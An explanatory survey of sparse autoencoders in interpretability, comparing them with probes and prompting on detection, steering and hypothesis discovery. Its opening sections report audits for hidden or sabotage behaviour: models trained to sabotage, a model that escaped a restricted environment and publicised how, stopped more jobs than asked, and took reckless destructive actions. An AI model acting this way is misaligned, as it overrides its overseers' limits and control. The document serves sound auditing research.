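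Using an SAE also requires access to the model's activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that outside auditors usually don't have this access before a model's release, so they can't use an SAE. Investigators who have both the original and the altered model can compare them instead. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) isolates planted behaviours by finding the main direction in which training changed the weights, without learning a dictionary.

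A well-planned audit can still depend mainly on reading what the model writes. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test at Anthropic with three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two that weren't. An automated system generated about 2,100 conversations and agent tasks for each model, but its summary and average scores clearly identified only one of the saboteurs. A human auditor who read the most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing, so the test doesn't cover concealed behaviour, where evidence from inside the model would matter most.

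### Features in audits of new models

A developer auditing a new model has no planted behaviour to check its findings against. Anthropic published an alignment assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, says the company trained an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradient attribution to find influential features. The features' labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

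The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* also describes striking behaviour that the audit recorded in early versions of the model. In one case, the model escaped from a restricted environment and then publicised how it did it. In another, a user asked it to stop one evaluation job and it stopped several. The Institute reports that features related to concealment and manipulation came up in the same audit. These features may have given the auditors hypotheses they would not otherwise have considered.

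But people can recognise an escape or an unauthorised shutdown from a transcript. The features might add evidence about how the model represented the action while carrying it out. Anthropic makes such a claim about a later model, Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. It says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

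A feature's activity is not enough to establish that a model is "aware". If the feature is usually active in text about wrongdoing, it may show that the model encodes an action as a violation, or it may respond to the subject matter, since stories about hacking often mention guilt and concealment. Auditors could check this by giving the model the same technical task with explicit permission. If the feature tracks the violation, it should be much weaker when the task is permitted. Auditors could then ablate the feature during the unauthorised task, with a matched control, to test whether it helped produce the action.

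## Discovering unknown concepts compared with detecting known ones

Someone auditing a new model doesn't know in advance which concept matters. But in the largest comparisons between SAEs and other methods, researchers chose the concepts beforehand, and SAEs mostly did worse than simpler tools.

### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. Ordinary probes used the language model Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text, while SAE probes used the 16 or 128 SAE features of that activation whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

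The researchers hoped SAE probes would do well on poor data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features has fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns. So they also tried as few as two training examples, very unbalanced classes, randomly flipped labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts.

Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task using validation data, because reporting the best of many SAE probes would have favoured SAEs unfairly. They did this with a toolkit of five ordinary methods and with the same toolkit plus SAE probes. With plentiful, balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes brought no meaningful gain with scarce or unbalanced data either. Validation data are a poor basis for choosing a method when labels are flipped or texts are altered,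 so in those cases the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

One of these failures came from a feature that was narrower than its label. A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

Another apparent advantage of SAE probes mostly disappeared when they were compared with a better baseline. In 2024, Bricken and other Anthropic researchers reported a small advantage for SAE probes that use each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time, but only 8.7% of the time when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

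### 500 concepts to detect and steer

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly tracked it. They did this for two layers in each of two Gemma models. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training texts and about 72 test texts, some with the concept and some without.

In the detection task, each method had to tell these texts apart. In the steering task, it had to make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2, separately for the concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scored zero overall.

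| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a few added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. This simple calculation beat the SAE at both tasks.

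The detection result depends as much on the labels as on the features. When Wu and colleagues used the training texts to choose a feature, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They accept that poor automatic labels explain part of the SAE's weakness. Word counts did almost as well as the feature chosen this way, so the task may depend largely on the presence of particular words. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

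### Google DeepMind's decision

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a more practical problem, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. These included requests that used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. They kept some jailbreaks and datasets out of training to see whether each method would generalise.

A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks and datasets. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also generalised worse than those trained on the original activations, which suggests the SAE discards relevant information.

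The team then gave fundamental research on SAEs lower priority. Smith and colleagues say their own result would not have justified this decision by itself, but that others had found similar failures and SAEs had known defects such as absorption. They still consider SAEs useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and cite their use in generating hypotheses about labelled text as one promising sign.

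### The argument for discovery

In *Position*, Peng and colleagues reply that these failures say little about what SAEs are best at. Their argument has four premises:

- In detection and steering, the concept is an input. The researcher names "basketball player", and the method acts on it.
- In discovery, the concept is an output. The researcher asks what predicts clicks on a headline, and the method has to supply the concept.
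- Supervised methods such as probes are poorly suited to listing candidates that nobody has named, whereas an SAE learns its list before anyone asks the question.
- An unreliable feature does less harm in discovery. Once it has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and ignore the feature. If a feature misses half the headlines about surprise, people can still mark all of them and compare the clicks.

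They also suggest that SAEs do worse at detection because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. That can't be the whole explanation, because discarding irrelevant information can help a probe when data are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues hoped for this effect but didn't find it.

### HypotheSAEs

The argument's main example comes from the same five people. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, present a method called HypotheSAEs and test it on headlines from the website Upworthy. The site showed visitors one of two headlines for the same article at random and recorded which got more clicks. The method has three steps:

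1. An existing model turns each headline into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that reflects its meaning. Researchers train a TopK SAE with roughly a thousand features on these embeddings, without using the clicks.
2. A regression with an L1 penalty predicts the clicks from the features. The researchers adjust the penalty until exactly 20 features remain.
3. The language model GPT-4o reads ten headlines that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, then describes the difference. It does this three times, and the researchers keep the description that best matches the feature.

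The test of the 20 descriptions used headlines from 4,400 new pairs and did not involve the features. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, marked which descriptions applied to each headline, and a regression then tested whether each description predicted clicks with the others held constant. Fifteen descriptions met the significance threshold of 0.0025, which was set to allow for 20 tests. References to being surprised or shocked predicted more clicks, and questions addressed to the reader predicted fewer.

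Movva and colleagues ran the same test on restaurant ratings and on the party of speakers in the US Congress. They compared three other methods, each of which also proposed 20 concepts per dataset:

| Method | Source of the concepts | Headlines | Restaurants | Speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | SAE features | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| NLParam | Neurons of a network trained on the outcome | 5 | 11 | 8 |
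| BERTopic | Clusters of similar texts | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| HypoGeniC | A language model prompted with labelled examples | 3 | 12 | 5 |

HypotheSAEs produced 45 significant concepts out of 60, while the next best method produced 24. Three researchers in computational science rated the significant concepts found in headlines and speeches. By majority vote, they judged 24 of the 30 concepts from HypotheSAEs helpful, 29 interpretable, and 23 both. The runner-up, BERTopic, had seven that were both.

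Individual concepts predicted clicks only weakly, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58. All 20 concepts together reached 0.69, slightly above the 0.62 to 0.66 of the other methods.

Movva and colleagues also compared their concepts for the speeches with n-grams, using 300 phrases of two or three words that an older study had linked to one party. Counts of these phrases predicted the party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding the 33 significant concepts from a longer run raised it to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 still mattered with the phrase counts held constant. A concept can also be clearer than a phrase. For example, the concept corresponding to "oil companies", a phrase linked to Democrats, was criticism of oil companies.

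In one test with a known answer, Movva and colleagues marked Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics, then had each method look for the topics. HypotheSAEs found two topics exactly, and its other three answers were somewhat too broad or too narrow. Its average F1 score was 0.58, compared with 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for each of the other methods.

### How far the distinction holds

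Peng and colleagues describe the main detection and steering tests correctly, but SAEs have also had disappointing results in discovery. In *AuditBench*, nobody told the investigating agent which behaviour to look for, and the SAE tool still didn't help much.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested discovery by using SAE features to look for faults in datasets. In a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, one of the most informative features responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. But an ordinary probe could have led to the same discovery. When the researchers ran one on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation. A supervised method can therefore reveal a concept that nobody named. However, a single probe mixes everything relevant into one direction, while an SAE can separate it into several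 features.

They found another fault in a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the language models considerably more often than a probe trained on the faulty labels. The feature and the probe were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Still, this suggests that features learned without labels have the advantage of not learning the labels' mistakes.

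Methods other than SAEs can also list unnamed concepts. Movva and colleagues replaced the SAE in their method with three alternatives, and the best of them produced 30 significant concepts, compared with 45 for the SAE. The SAE's features were easier to describe accurately, with an average F1 score of 0.84 against 0.64, and overlapped less. Movva and colleagues didn't test an SAE with random directions, though Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs can score nearly as well as trained ones. Surprise, which Peng and colleagues give as an example of an unknown concept, was also among NLParam's significant concepts for headlines.

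SAEs can also do well with known concepts, as Peng and colleagues concede. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs came close to LoRA on the *AxBench* steering test when a supervised procedure selected and labelled the features. In the original results, LoRA was well behind prompting, especially on the larger model. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a case where labelled data were scarce and ablating SAE features worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Smith and colleagues regard most such successes as niche or contrived.

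### Checking a concept without its feature

When people can state the concept, labelling the data directly is a good safeguard against unreliable features. For example, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* reports that Grok 4 is more careful than other leading models to state its assumptions. Anyone can test that by reading a sample of answers, even if the feature that suggested it was unreliable. *AxBench* did not include this check, so a bad feature directly lowered the SAE's score.

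Movva and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a good description of a predictive feature should itself be predictive. Let *S* be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without some property, ignoring its sign. For an outcome between 0 and 1, they prove that

*S*(description) ≥ *S*(feature) − δ

where

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the concept and without the active feature)

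If precision and recall are both 0.84, δ is at least 0.16. The significant concepts for headlines had *S* values between 0.09 and 0.26. For a feature with an *S* of 0.16, the theorem guarantees only that the description's *S* is at least zero, so the evidence for these concepts comes from labelling new headlines rather than from the theorem.

Labelling can remove wrong proposals but can't recover concepts that were never proposed. If a feature misses most relevant texts, the regression in the second step may not select it, and then nobody will think to label the data for its concept.

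A concept that passes can also be a stand-in for something else. One SAE feature from the speeches responded to mentions of North Dakota. If most of the state's members of Congress belonged to one party, the feature would predict party without revealing anything about how the parties argue. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers control for confounding variables when selecting features. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) takes its features from an SAE trained on a separate collection of text, then applies formal statistical tests to the data of interest.

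### Concepts without a name

Peng and colleagues illustrate the safeguard with headlines and a language model's addition, where the concept can be defined in words or numbers. They also suggest using SAEs in biology, but Movva and colleagues leave images and proteins to future work.

The safeguard can work outside text if there is another way to measure the concept. In the Alzheimer's study, Goodfire could calculate fragment lengths without using Pleiades. Biologists could measure the white patch on the butterflies' wings. But if experts can't see what a group of cell images has in common, they can't label new images. Using the feature to label them would repeat its errors.

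But a feature doesn't strictly need a name. Schut and colleagues tested hard-to-describe chess concepts by checking whether players could learn them from examples. Biologists could study images that activate a feature strongly and weakly, then sort new images from another laboratory. If several biologists independently sorted the images the same way, their judgements could replace the feature, even if none could explain the rule. If they disagreed, researchers would need a physical experiment.

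### Prompting a current language model

The comparison with prompting may be out of date. Movva and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024, and argued that language models could consider only a few examples at a time. Their 8,800 training pairs of headlines probably contain a few hundred thousand tokens, which would now fit in a single prompt for models that accept a million, although the 200,000 restaurant reviews would not. Even a model that can read thousands of headlines may still be bad at judging which differences go with more clicks, while a regression calculates this directly.

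On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while HypoGeniC took more than nine hours and cost $11.02, even though it used less than a fifth of the training data.

Text-based tools beat the SAE tool in the 2026 results from *AuditBench*, but this is only indirect evidence because the agent was looking for one planted behaviour in a model. HypotheSAEs should have more of an advantage when the task is to find many weak patterns in a large labelled dataset.

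Movva and colleagues compared 15 headline concepts from HypotheSAEs with five that an earlier study had obtained by prompting a language model. The five alone predicted clicks with an AUROC of 0.59. Adding the 15 raised this to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant after controlling for the five. Repeating this test with concepts from a current language model would show how much the SAE still adds.
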